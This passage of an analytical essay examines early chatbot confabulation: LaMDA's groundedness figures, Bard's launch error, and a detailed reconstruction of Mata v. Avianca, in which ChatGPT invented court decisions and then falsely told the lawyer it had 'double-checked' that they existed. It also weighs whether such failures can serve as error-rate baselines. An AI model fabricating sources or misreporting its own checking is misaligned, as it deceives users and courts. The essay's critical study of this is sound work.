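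LaMDA drafted a reply, checked it by sending queries to a set of tools that included a search system, and then revised it based on the results. In one example, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The searches turned up no support for this, and the final reply instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arranging, with a link.

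| Groundedness | After pretraining only | Full LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 73.2% |

So even in the best version, 26.8% of the responses that made factual claims were unsupported. The paper's other figures imply that about 85% of its responses made such claims, so roughly 180 of the 784 were unsupported. Search accounted for only part of the improvement, because further training for quality and safety had raised the largest model from 57.9% to 67.9% before it learned to use the tools.

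The 26.8% figure is not quite a rate of confabulation, because an unsupported response may be true and a supported one can repeat a source's mistake. But some of the failed responses that Thoppilan and colleagues printed are plainly false. LaMDA correctly replied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the Moon, but three questions later it replied that he had brought back rock samples from there.

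Bard probably started from a weaker position than the 137-billion-parameter model. Google launched it with a "lightweight" and "much smaller" version of LaMDA, and smaller versions were less grounded. If Bard performed like the 8-billion-parameter model, more than a third of its factual responses would lack support. But Google did not give Bard's size in the announcement and had had a year to improve the system, so the paper offers only a rough idea of how Bard would perform. Later studies that counted Bard's invented references are a better guide to the product. The paper does show that Google had good reason to check the answer before advertising it.

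By July 2023 Google was describing Bard more cautiously. Fortune (2023) reported that Debbie Weinstein, Google's UK head, said Bard was "not really the place" to look up specific facts and advised people to check its answers with an ordinary search engine. Such a check might not have caught the telescope error in February, since Google Search had given PetaPixel the same wrong answer.

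## The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca, 2023

Three weeks after Bard's telescope error, a New York law firm filed a court document that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. This failure left much better evidence than Galactica's or Bard's. One of the lawyers gave the court his conversation with the chatbot, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, checked the invented decisions against real court records. The main account is Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (22 June 2023).

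### A lawsuit five months late

On 27 August 2019 a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee during an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued the airline in a New York state court in July 2020. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in the US that May, and such a filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the first suit, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022.

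Avianca moved the new suit to federal court and in January 2023 asked Castel to dismiss it as filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata's had run out in August 2021. His lawyers argued either that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead, or that the bankruptcy had "tolled" the treaty's limit, meaning paused it while the bankruptcy lasted.

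Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for about 30 years, did the research. He worked in state courts and was not admitted to practise in this federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used the legal research service Fastcase and had no subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main databases of American case law. Schwartz found that he could not search federal cases on Fastcase. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger's *Memorandum of Law* (2023), the brief his lawyers later wrote, attributes this to a billing error.

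He turned to ChatGPT, which he knew about from his college-aged children and from articles. He said in his sworn explanation that he had taken it for "a highly sophisticated search engine". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces most of that explanation.

### What Schwartz asked for

His first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. The reply described the treaty, time limits and bankruptcy in general terms and cited no cases. It cautioned that the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, then concluded that bankruptcy does pause the time limit. Even the caution was doubtful because, as Castel pointed out, courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to set a uniform time limit across countries.

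Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of the same proposition. It returned three cases with citations, summaries and long, favourable quotations. He asked for "specific holdings in federal cases" in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the limitation period. He also typed "show me more cases" and "give me some cases" in which the treaty allowed such a pause. When he asked to see a particular decision, ChatGPT began its reply with "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt.

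In each of these prompts, Schwartz assumed that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing and asked for legal authority to support that. According to Inner City Press's notes of the hearing, Castel pressed him on whether he had wanted an objective view or just cases for his side. Schwartz answered that he had asked for "its analysis", but in the prompts that Castel quoted, he asked only for support for one side.

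Avianca's lawyers said that Mata had cited no existing authority for the tolling argument, and the court later rejected it. LexPlug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary of the ruling on the motion to dismiss, describes the two-year limit as one that not even a bankruptcy stay can extend. A lawyer searching Westlaw for supporting cases would therefore probably have found nothing useful, which would have been a warning. ChatGPT had no empty results page to give that warning, and because the form of a citation is a pattern, like spelling, it could fill in the parties, volume, page, court and year for a case that no court ever decided.

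### The filing of 1 March

LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) runs to ten pages and cites 13 court decisions, seven of which do not exist. Of the six real ones, Castel found that only *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a Supreme Court decision on when to dismiss a complaint, fully supported the point for which the filing cited it. One other supported its point in part, and the filing misdescribed the remaining four. In total, 11 of the 13 citations were invented or misdescribed.

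The tolling argument rested on a chain of invented cases. The filing quotes at length from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, supposedly ruled that bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit. The quoted passage relies on an earlier decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the filing also quotes, and the *Zicherman* passage relies in turn on *Miller v. United Airlines*. None of the three exists as cited. The other four invented cases, *Shaboon*, *Peterson*, *Martinez* and *Durden*, are about whether passengers can sue airlines in state courts, which would not by itself have settled which time limit applied.

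LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury without reading any of the decisions. He told Castel that he had checked it for flow and "large grammatical errors". The document calls the client Roberta Mata in some places and Roberto in others.

### Ten weeks from warning to admission

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. They wrote that the few they had found did not support the points for which Mata's lawyers cited them. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) quotes their passage on *Varghese*, in which they wrote that they had searched by name and by citation and had found no case "bearing any resemblance to it".

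LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but testified that he assumed ChatGPT had found the case somewhere and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither man withdrew the filing.

Castel searched too and could not find several of the cases. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions or have the suit dismissed, and on 12 April he added *Zicherman*. LoDuca asked for an extra week, falsely saying he was on vacation. He later admitted under questioning that it was Schwartz who was away.

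LoDuca's *Response in Opposition to Motion* (2023), filed on 25 April, attached eight documents. Two were real decisions that Schwartz had found on Fastcase. He had gone back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six. Willison noticed that the first five exhibits were scanned screenshots, with an arrow from ChatGPT's interface visible in each. LoDuca warned in his affidavit that the six might be incomplete and contain "only what is made available by online database", but he did not name the database. He also conceded that he could not find *Zicherman*. Schwartz, who had drafted the affidavit for LoDuca to sign, notarised it with the date 25 January.

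The next day Avianca's lawyers told the court that they had looked up the docket numbers on two of the documents and found different cases. On 4 May, Judge Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) listed six decisions that appeared to be bogus and required LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023) was the first admission that the six had come from ChatGPT. It reached the court on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's first warning.

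### Inside Varghese

The *Varghese* excerpt resembles an appeals court opinion. It has a caption, a docket number in the right format and the names of three real federal judges, but most of these details turn out to be wrong when someone looks them up.

| Detail | In the excerpt | In the court records |
|---|---|---|
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
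| Printed reports | Volume 925, page 1339 | Part of *J.D. v. Azar*, from another appeals court |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh |
| Party | Varghese | No party of that name in the Eleventh Circuit's electronic files, which go back to 2010 |

Higginbotham's name proves little by itself, because federal judges sometimes sit on other courts as visitors. Maulsby and colleagues pointed out that the excerpt has an asterisk beside his name, which could mean he was visiting.

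Individual sentences in the excerpt sound like a judge's writing, but together they don't describe a single lawsuit. At first the plaintiff is Susan Varghese, who is suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who complains that the airline overbooked a flight from Bangkok to New York and would not let him board. After a court dismisses his claim, he files for bankruptcy as a tactic under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, but later the bankruptcy is under Chapter 13, which has different rules. The airline is also bankrupt, in China. An arbitration appears without explanation, and the text stops before the court reaches a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

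Castel also looked up 12 decisions that the excerpt cites. Six do not exist as cited. For four of these, he found no trace of the named case, and the page given held a different case or an unrelated order. The other two share their names with real decisions. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, but that case concerned the damages relatives can recover after a death, not bankruptcy. The page ChatGPT gave for its *Zicherman* belongs to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe.

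The remaining six decisions are real, with correct names and page numbers, but the excerpt misdescribes them:

- *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* does not contain the sentence on the purpose of the Montreal Convention that the excerpt quotes from it.
- *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch*, cited on the effect of a bankruptcy stay, is about whether a federal court should have waited for the courts of New Mexico.
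- *In re Rimstat* deals with sanctions for lawyers' misconduct under Rule 11, the rule that Castel was about to apply to Schwartz and LoDuca.
- *Begier v. I.R.S.* is about tax payments that a bankruptcy trustee may recover.
- *In re PPI Enterprises* does not discuss the bankruptcy stay, and the excerpt assigns it to the wrong appeals court.
- *In re Gandy* is about a refusal to send a dispute to arbitration.

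Three of these six are Supreme Court decisions, which other texts cite often. This may be why ChatGPT reproduced their citations correctly, just as Galactica rarely invented a title when the right paper was famous. But ChatGPT did not reproduce the contents of the decisions correctly.

The other invented opinions have faults that a careful reader could catch without a database. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to the 1991 crash of a United Airlines plane flying from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also dates United's bankruptcy filing to 1992, ten years too early. *Petersen*, as the copy spells it, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

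### When did he ask whether Varghese was real?

Along with his admission, Schwartz filed screenshots of a further exchange in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply was "Yes" (Lat, 2023, *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*). When he asked for the source, ChatGPT returned an apology for earlier confusion and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He asked whether the other cases were fake and got a similar assurance.

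Willison objected that ChatGPT had not double-checked anything, because it had no means of doing so. People who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked, so a model trained on their conversations will tend to reply the same way. ChatGPT's assurance therefore added no evidence that the case was real, because it came from the same process that had produced the case.

The screenshots are undated, and Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT about the cases. His affidavit of 25 May stated that ChatGPT had provided the cases and "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before relying on them. In his declaration of 6 June, he said that he asked only after Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. His lawyers used both versions in their brief. They wrote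 in the account of the facts that Schwartz already understood that the case did not exist when he asked, but argued a few pages later that he saw no need at the time to doubt the assurance.

The timing affects how much ChatGPT's assurance contributed to the false filings. If Schwartz asked for it before filing, he made a poor attempt at a check, which failed because ChatGPT's answer was wrong. If he asked in May, the assurance had no effect on anything he gave the court. Castel did not settle the date, but he treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

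### What the penalty was for

Neumeister (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the two lawyers apologised at the hearing on 8 June and blamed ChatGPT for tricking them. Two weeks later Castel held Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. He began his order by saying that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the document, and after that a court can punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. If the judge raises the matter himself, the lawyer doesn't get those 21 days, so the judge must find subjective bad faith. This higher standard applied in Mata because Avianca had not asked for sanctions.

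Maulsby and colleagues argued that Schwartz did not meet that standard. They cited an earlier decision by Castel that required proof of "actual knowledge", and argued that Schwartz had not known the cases were fake. They also sensibly pointed out that any lawyer would expect the other side to expose such a fraud quickly. It is hard to see why he would have attempted one deliberately in a knee injury case.

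Castel answered with the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats a person as knowing something if they are aware that it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. By 25 April Schwartz had read Avianca's reply and understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either. He had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He still submitted the excerpts, without mentioning his failed search or ChatGPT. He later admitted in writing that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing he agreed that ChatGPT had been his research.

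Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith as early as March, when he signed the filing without reading a single case, and again in April, when he swore to the affidavit with no basis for it. He counted LoDuca's lie about the vacation as further evidence. The penalty was therefore partly for conduct before the warning. But Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

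The judge kept the penalty low because the lawyers had no disciplinary history, had not acted for financial gain and had already received a lot of bad publicity. He also ordered them to send his decision to Mata and to the judges named on the fake opinions. He did not require an apology because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". The lawyers apologised anyway, to Mata and seven judges, according to Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

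### How many cases did ChatGPT invent?

Accounts of *Mata* give different totals because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Decisions that Schwartz admitted getting from ChatGPT and that Castel found to be fake |
| 7 | Decisions in the March filing that Avianca's lawyers could not find |
| 9 | Decisions that Castel ordered LoDuca to produce |
| 10 | Fabricated decisions in Charlotin's database |
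| 12 | The six admitted fakes and six more that the *Varghese* excerpt cites |

The counts of six and seven almost certainly differ because of *Zicherman*. The March filing quotes it at length, but Schwartz never produced a copy, so the list of fake opinions omits it. The count of nine includes the two real decisions from Fastcase, so it is not a count of fabrications.

Charlotin does not list his ten. Maulsby and colleagues also arrive at ten, by adding to the six admitted fakes four cases that appear inside *Varghese*. Castel named four such cases in his order of 4 May and two more in his June order, which makes twelve. On the widest count, there were seven invented citations in the March filing and at least twelve in the March and April filings together. The total can therefore double depending on whether the counter also checks the cases cited in the fake opinions.

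### ChatGPT's failure and the lawyers' failure

ChatGPT produced cases that did not exist, wrote out passages from them on request, and generated an assurance that they were real. Each time, it could have replied that it knew of no such case. When Willison asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese* on 27 May 2023, some attempts produced a realistic fake and others produced an apology that it could find no information about the case.

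Because the fakes were hard to reproduce, Willison wondered whether the April excerpts were an attempt to cover up an innocent mistake. The chat history that Schwartz filed on 6 June makes this less likely. It includes ChatGPT's excerpts from *Varghese*, *Zicherman* and *Miller*, and Castel accepted that the chatbot had generated the fake opinions.

The lawyers failed to check the cases they cited. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He could also have used Westlaw at a bar association library, though he said this had not occurred to him. Avianca's lawyers found the problem through ordinary searches within two weeks of the filing.

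ChatGPT's home page warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Maulsby and colleagues replied that the same could be said of almost any web search, and that the warning would not lead a reasonable person to expect invented cases. That is a fair criticism of the warning, but it can't excuse a lawyer who has looked for a case and failed to find it.

ChatGPT's invention of cases and Schwartz's failure to check them were separate failures. If Schwartz had looked up the citations in February, ChatGPT would still have invented just as many cases, but nobody outside his office would have heard of them. Lat passed on a report that a partner at a large law firm had received memos with fake citations from at least two junior lawyers. The partner noticed the fake citations, and they never led to a court case.

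### Four earlier rulings and reports

Castel described the situation on 4 May as "unprecedented", and UNC Law Library calls *Mata* the "patient zero" of hallucination cases. Charlotin's database contains four entries with earlier dates than the sanctions order:

- On 14 April 2023 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for an improper submission that came with a "fable" he had written with ChatGPT. The database classes the fable as a fabricated submission and not as invented case law.
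- On 8 May the Court of Appeal in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a Mr Nash, who represented himself, and described authorities he had cited as fictitious. The court thought that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT.
- On 29 May a self-represented litigant in Manchester was reported to have used invented citations, though it is unclear whether the court made a formal decision.
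- On 14 June a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

So *Mata* was not the first ruling on AI-generated falsehoods in court. But all four dates fall after the March filing, and only the Brazilian one precedes Castel's order of 4 May. The database gives the dates of rulings or reports, not of the filings behind them, so it can't establish who first cited an invented case to a judge. *Mata* is still its earliest entry in which a lawyer cited court decisions that a chatbot had made up.

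### Varghese on Westlaw and Lexis

Castel attached the *Varghese* excerpt to his June order, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis copy new decisions into their databases, and at first both included the full text of the fake opinion with his order and added links to the citations inside it. As a result, the fake opinion could be found for a few days on both services, where ChatGPT had falsely said it was available.

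UNC Law Library's account comes from a librarian who was refreshing both services on the night of the ruling and wrote to contacts at the companies the next morning. Within days the companies had added disclaimers and replaced the opinion's text with an image, so that people could read it but a search would not find its words. The lawyers defending Schwartz had made a similar mistake, listing three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, and they corrected it themselves.

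By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw. The only other court to have cited *Varghese* was the Fifth Circuit, which used the case as an example of the danger when it disciplined a lawyer in a 2026 decision.

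## Whether three famous failures can serve as a baseline

A baseline is a starting measurement that later measurements of the same quantity can be compared with. To get one from Galactica, Bard or *Mata v. Avianca*, an analyst would need an error rate and a way to measure the same rate in a newer model. All three cases fall short, mainly because they are known only for what went wrong.

### Seven tests

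An analyst would apply the tests roughly in this order, since nobody can look for a total before deciding what to count.

1. The figure covers one kind of error. In a 2026 decision of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 fabricated quotations and five misrepresentations of law or fact in a lawyer's brief, but no invented cases. If an analyst counted only invented cases, that brief would score zero, against seven for the March filing in *Mata*, and would look flawless.
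2. The analyst knows the total, such as the number of citations the model produced. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a total the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.
3. Nobody chose the sample because it contained failures.
4. The task and the wording of the prompt stay the same. A request for cases that support a claim probably invites more invention than a question about whether the claim is true.
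5. The analyst knows the model version. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.
6. The record separates the model's errors from those of the people using it.
7. Somebody else can repeat the measurement.

| Test | Galactica's demo | Bard's advertisement | March filing in *Mata* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of error | No: false claims, invented papers, offensive text | Yes: one false fact | No: invented and misdescribed cases |
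| Known total | No | Three statements | 13 citations |
| Not chosen for failures | No | No | No |
| Fixed task and prompt | No | Yes | Prompts on record, but improvised |
| Known model version | Yes | No | Product name only |
| Model and human errors separate | Partly | Yes, if the animation showed Bard's real output | Partly |
| Repeatable | Yes, from the published weights | No | Only roughly |

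Of the three cases, Galactica offers the best access to the model, because Meta published the weights. The demo is a poor baseline in almost every other respect. Users typed whatever they liked, some of them supplied the false premise, and nobody counted the answers. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry for Galactica, *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022), combines racist remarks and false science in a single incident. Testing the downloaded model today would create a new baseline but would not recover one from the demo's two days in November 2022.

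Bard's error is the easiest to define, because Bard answered one prompt with three statements and one was false. Even if those three statements were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Outsiders couldn't collect more answers because, as Gizmodo reported, only a small number of testers had access. Google also presumably picked the answer as a good example, which would make Bard look more accurate than it was, while people remember the answer because it was wrong, which makes Bard look less accurate. Nobody can tell how far these two effects cancel out.

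In *Mata*, seven of the 13 decisions cited in the March 2023 filing, or 54%, did not exist. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a later case in the same New York federal court, Judge Failla recounts telling a lawyer that a quarter of the cases in his June 2025 brief were fake. He corrected the figure to 14 out of 60, or 23%. That is less than half the share in *Mata*, but it may not mean that invented cases became less common.

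We can't tell from these two briefs, because both drew the courts' attention by containing fakes, and a brief without any would never have entered the comparison. A lawyer can also lower the share of fakes by looking up half the citations before filing, even if the model is the same. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* said he searched Google Scholar and the research service vLex, then ran his brief through three rounds of AI review, which he suggested had introduced the errors. Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and never checked them. She did not identify which program invented them, so the model version is unknown for the later figure too.

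Putting Schwartz's surviving prompts from *Mata* to a current model would not be a fair test, because the case is now too famous. Hundreds of court decisions and many articles discuss it, and developers have probably trained later models on some of them, as well as on corrections of Bard's claim about the telescope. A model could therefore recognise *Varghese* as fake and still invent cases on another obscure point of law.

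The tasks also differed. Galactica wrote free-form scientific text for the public, Bard answered one question for an advertisement, and ChatGPT responded to leading questions from a lawyer who needed a particular answer. Even with perfect records, an analyst could not combine a wrong article, a wrong sentence and a wrong citation into one error rate for early chatbots.

### What one error reveals about the rate

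Suppose people scrutinise n public answers from a chatbot, and each answer has a probability r of containing an error, independently of the others. The probability that at least one answer contains an error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model makes independent errors at a rate of 5%, the chance of at least one error in 100 answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At an error rate of 50%, the chance is almost exactly 100%.

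| Error rate | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A famous error is very weak evidence of whether a chatbot is wrong 5% or 50% of the time. If someone thought the two rates equally likely, learning only that 100 answers included at least one error would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 50.1%. A full count of the errors would be far more informative, because exactly five wrong answers in 100 will occur about 18% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and practically never if it is 50%.

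The bottom row of the first column matters for Bard. If Google had published a single answer chosen at random, an error in it would be ten times as likely at an error rate of 50% as at 5%. But Google probably didn't choose at random, and other companies were also showing off chatbots, any of which could have made the mistake that became famous. Microsoft's demonstration, the day after Google published Bard's answer, contained more errors but drew far less attention.

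Growth in use makes the problem worse. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 1% are wrong. Its successor gives ten million, of which 0.1% are wrong. The newer system has a tenth of the error rate but produces 10,000 wrong answers a day instead of 1,000. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) notes that when a popular language model has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of people.

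### What the cases can establish

A single example can show that a kind of error is possible, whatever its rate. Galactica showed that a model trained mostly on scientific papers can invent papers, and *Mata* showed that a chatbot can write several pages of a judgment that no court ever gave. Researchers can also use the cases to decide what to test for. The *Varghese* excerpt, for example, misdescribed real decisions, an error that a test would miss if it only checked whether a cited decision exists.

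The three failures also show when the public was warned, which matters in law. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) explains that when invented citations first appeared in filings, lawyers could plausibly say they hadn't known that AI could make things up. By February 2026 Elrod would not accept this, writing that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

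Warnings do not always change behaviour, however. In 2023 Willison hoped that *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, linking to Charlotin's database, he called that assumption naive. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that suggests why. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked its summaries significantly more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its mathematics. Some said they already trusted it with mathematics, and others said the time limit had kept them from checking.

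### Milestones and incident counts

Writers often treat *Mata* as the start of a worsening trend. Elrod opens her account with it, cites 239 cases of hallucination by US lawyers in Charlotin's database, and concludes that the problem is "getting worse—not better". Bloomberg Government likewise measures the growing burden on judges from the "first prominent instance" in 2023.

These statements are fair as descriptions of the courts, since a judge's workload depends on how many bad filings arrive, however many good ones other lawyers file. But they don't show that models confabulate more often than before. Elrod also writes that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight", citing OpenAI's account of its causes. The research behind that account, however, concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

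People who maintain databases of AI incidents are more cautious about trends. If reported harms double in a year, Santoro writes, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. Without a total, we can't tell from the data which of these explains the increase.

Each database also has its own rules about what counts. The AI Incident Database has three press and social-media reports for Galactica and 14 for Bard, and treats each affair as one incident. More reports mostly reflect more press attention. In December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, McGregor, Paeth and Lam predicted in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that generative models would soon make the curve of incidents vertical. They therefore introduced the "variant", a repeat failure with the same causes, similar harms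 and the same system, which editors group under the original incident. This is sensible for a database, but it means a chatbot could repeat a known error any number of times without adding an incident.

The year assigned to a failure can also depend on which date is used. The AI Incident Database lists the *Fletcher* case as *Incident 1453*. Its editors place the misconduct in early September 2025 but date the incident to 18 December, when the court demanded an explanation. The penalty followed in February 2026, so the case could be counted in either year.

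*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's count had passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. But reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. This could mean that models became more truthful, or just as easily that journalists no longer found a chatbot's false answer worth a story.

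The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers incidents from the news automatically, listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm) in September 2026. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with OpenAI's language models in November 2024. The OECD is reclassifying earlier events by the new method, and until it finishes, a jump in the series may come from the change of method.

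The monitor is more useful than a bare count because its incidents can be compared with the total number of AI-related events in the news, which helps to separate growing harm from growing coverage. OECD (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was rising but had stayed stable relative to that total. However, the total counts news events rather than chatbot answers, so the ratio isn't an error rate for any model.

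*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that incident records can be useful despite heavy sampling bias if researchers compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a response. For *Mata* and *Flycatcher*, this means studying how the courts reacted rather than how often the software was wrong.

### A baseline for tolerance

The early cases might instead serve as a baseline for how much confabulation people will tolerate. Meta withdrew Galactica's demo after two days, while OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the same weakness and kept it online. This difference may not mean that tolerance rose very quickly, because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference is a more serious fault than in casual conversation.

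Courts have become less tolerant, though the penalties have not risen steadily.

| Date | Case or court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata* | $5,000 |
| December 2025 | Federal court in Oregon | $15,500 |
| February 2026 | *Flycatcher* | Default judgment against the lawyer's client |
| February 2026 | Tenth Circuit | $1,000 |
| February 2026 | *Fletcher* | $2,500 |
| October 2026 | New York federal court | Nearly $39,000 in payment to other lawyers |
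| November 2026 | Federal court in Delaware | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers |

The most severe penalties have grown. In *Flycatcher*, Failla ended the case against the client because the lawyer kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. The payment of nearly $39,000 almost certainly comes from the same case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions, and Failla had invited the lawyers who exposed the false citations to apply for their fees.

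Ordinary fines have not grown in the same way. The penalty in *Fletcher* was half that in *Mata*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reported the $1,000 sanction, and Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported the sanctions in Delaware. In *LeTennier*, another recent case, $5,000 of the penalty was for hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The penalty in *Mata* was also $5,000.

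Comparing $5,000 with $39,000 also exaggerates the change, because the first was a fine and the second compensated lawyers for their work. Avianca had not asked for sanctions, so the $5,000 did not include its lawyers' costs. Bloomberg Government attributes the largest payments, including $59,500 in Illinois, to opposing lawyers who have learned they can ask for their costs.

Dishonesty about the mistake still makes the punishment worse, as it did in *Mata*. Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) finds other changes since 2023: appeals courts are building a body of decisions on the subject, state courts and bar associations are issuing rules, and some judges' disappointment is now "palpable".

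### Pauly's shifting baseline

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal. As the stocks shrink, each new generation starts from a lower level, and later scientists see nothing unusual in a loss that would have alarmed the first. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, the writer George Monbiot applies the idea to the UK, where he says people think of land as natural even though sheep farming has stripped it of birds and insects.

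The contrast between Galactica and ChatGPT is a poor example of changing expectations. The two weeks between their releases were too short for people to forget what they used to expect. Many who accepted ChatGPT knew that it made things up but tolerated the errors because they found it useful.

The courts are closer to a counterexample. Judges have a written record of the earlier standard, and they keep going back to it. Failla relied on *Mata* in setting out the test for bad faith. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* also cited *Mata*, arguing that he had behaved better than the lawyers in that case. He supported this with a quotation he attributed to Castel's decision, but the decision does not contain it. Failla traced the words to a 2023 article about the case.

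News coverage may fit the idea better. If reporters come to see chatbots' false answers as ordinary, they will stop writing about them, and databases built from the news will record fewer failures even if the error rate stays the same. Atherton described this risk in warning Booth that present harms could become "part of the background noise". The fall in misinformation reports during 2025 doesn't prove that this has happened.

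Pauly defends anecdotes because fisheries scientists often dismiss old information that could correct their idea of what is normal. The three AI failures deserve the same defence because they record what early systems could get wrong. But an old account of a catch can include its size, which scientists can compare with catches today, while no account of these failures includes the share of answers that were wrong.

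## Error rates measured on chatbots of the same period

From 2023, researchers gave fixed sets of questions to chatbots of the same generation as Bard and the early ChatGPT and counted the errors. The rate of invented references in literature reviews can replace the anecdote about Galactica's demo, the rate of false statements in exam answers can replace Bard's telescope error, and the rate of wrong answers about court decisions can replace *Mata v. Avianca*. Each rate applies only to one task, prompt and scoring method, and changing any of these can change the rate more than switching to a new model does.

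### Invented references in 2023

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) is based on 84 short literature reviews that ChatGPT wrote for the study in the first week of April 2023, between the two filings of fake cases in *Mata*. GPT-3.5 wrote 42 of the reviews and GPT-4 wrote the other 42. The topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, were typical of first-year university essays. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and "at least 5 scholarly resources".

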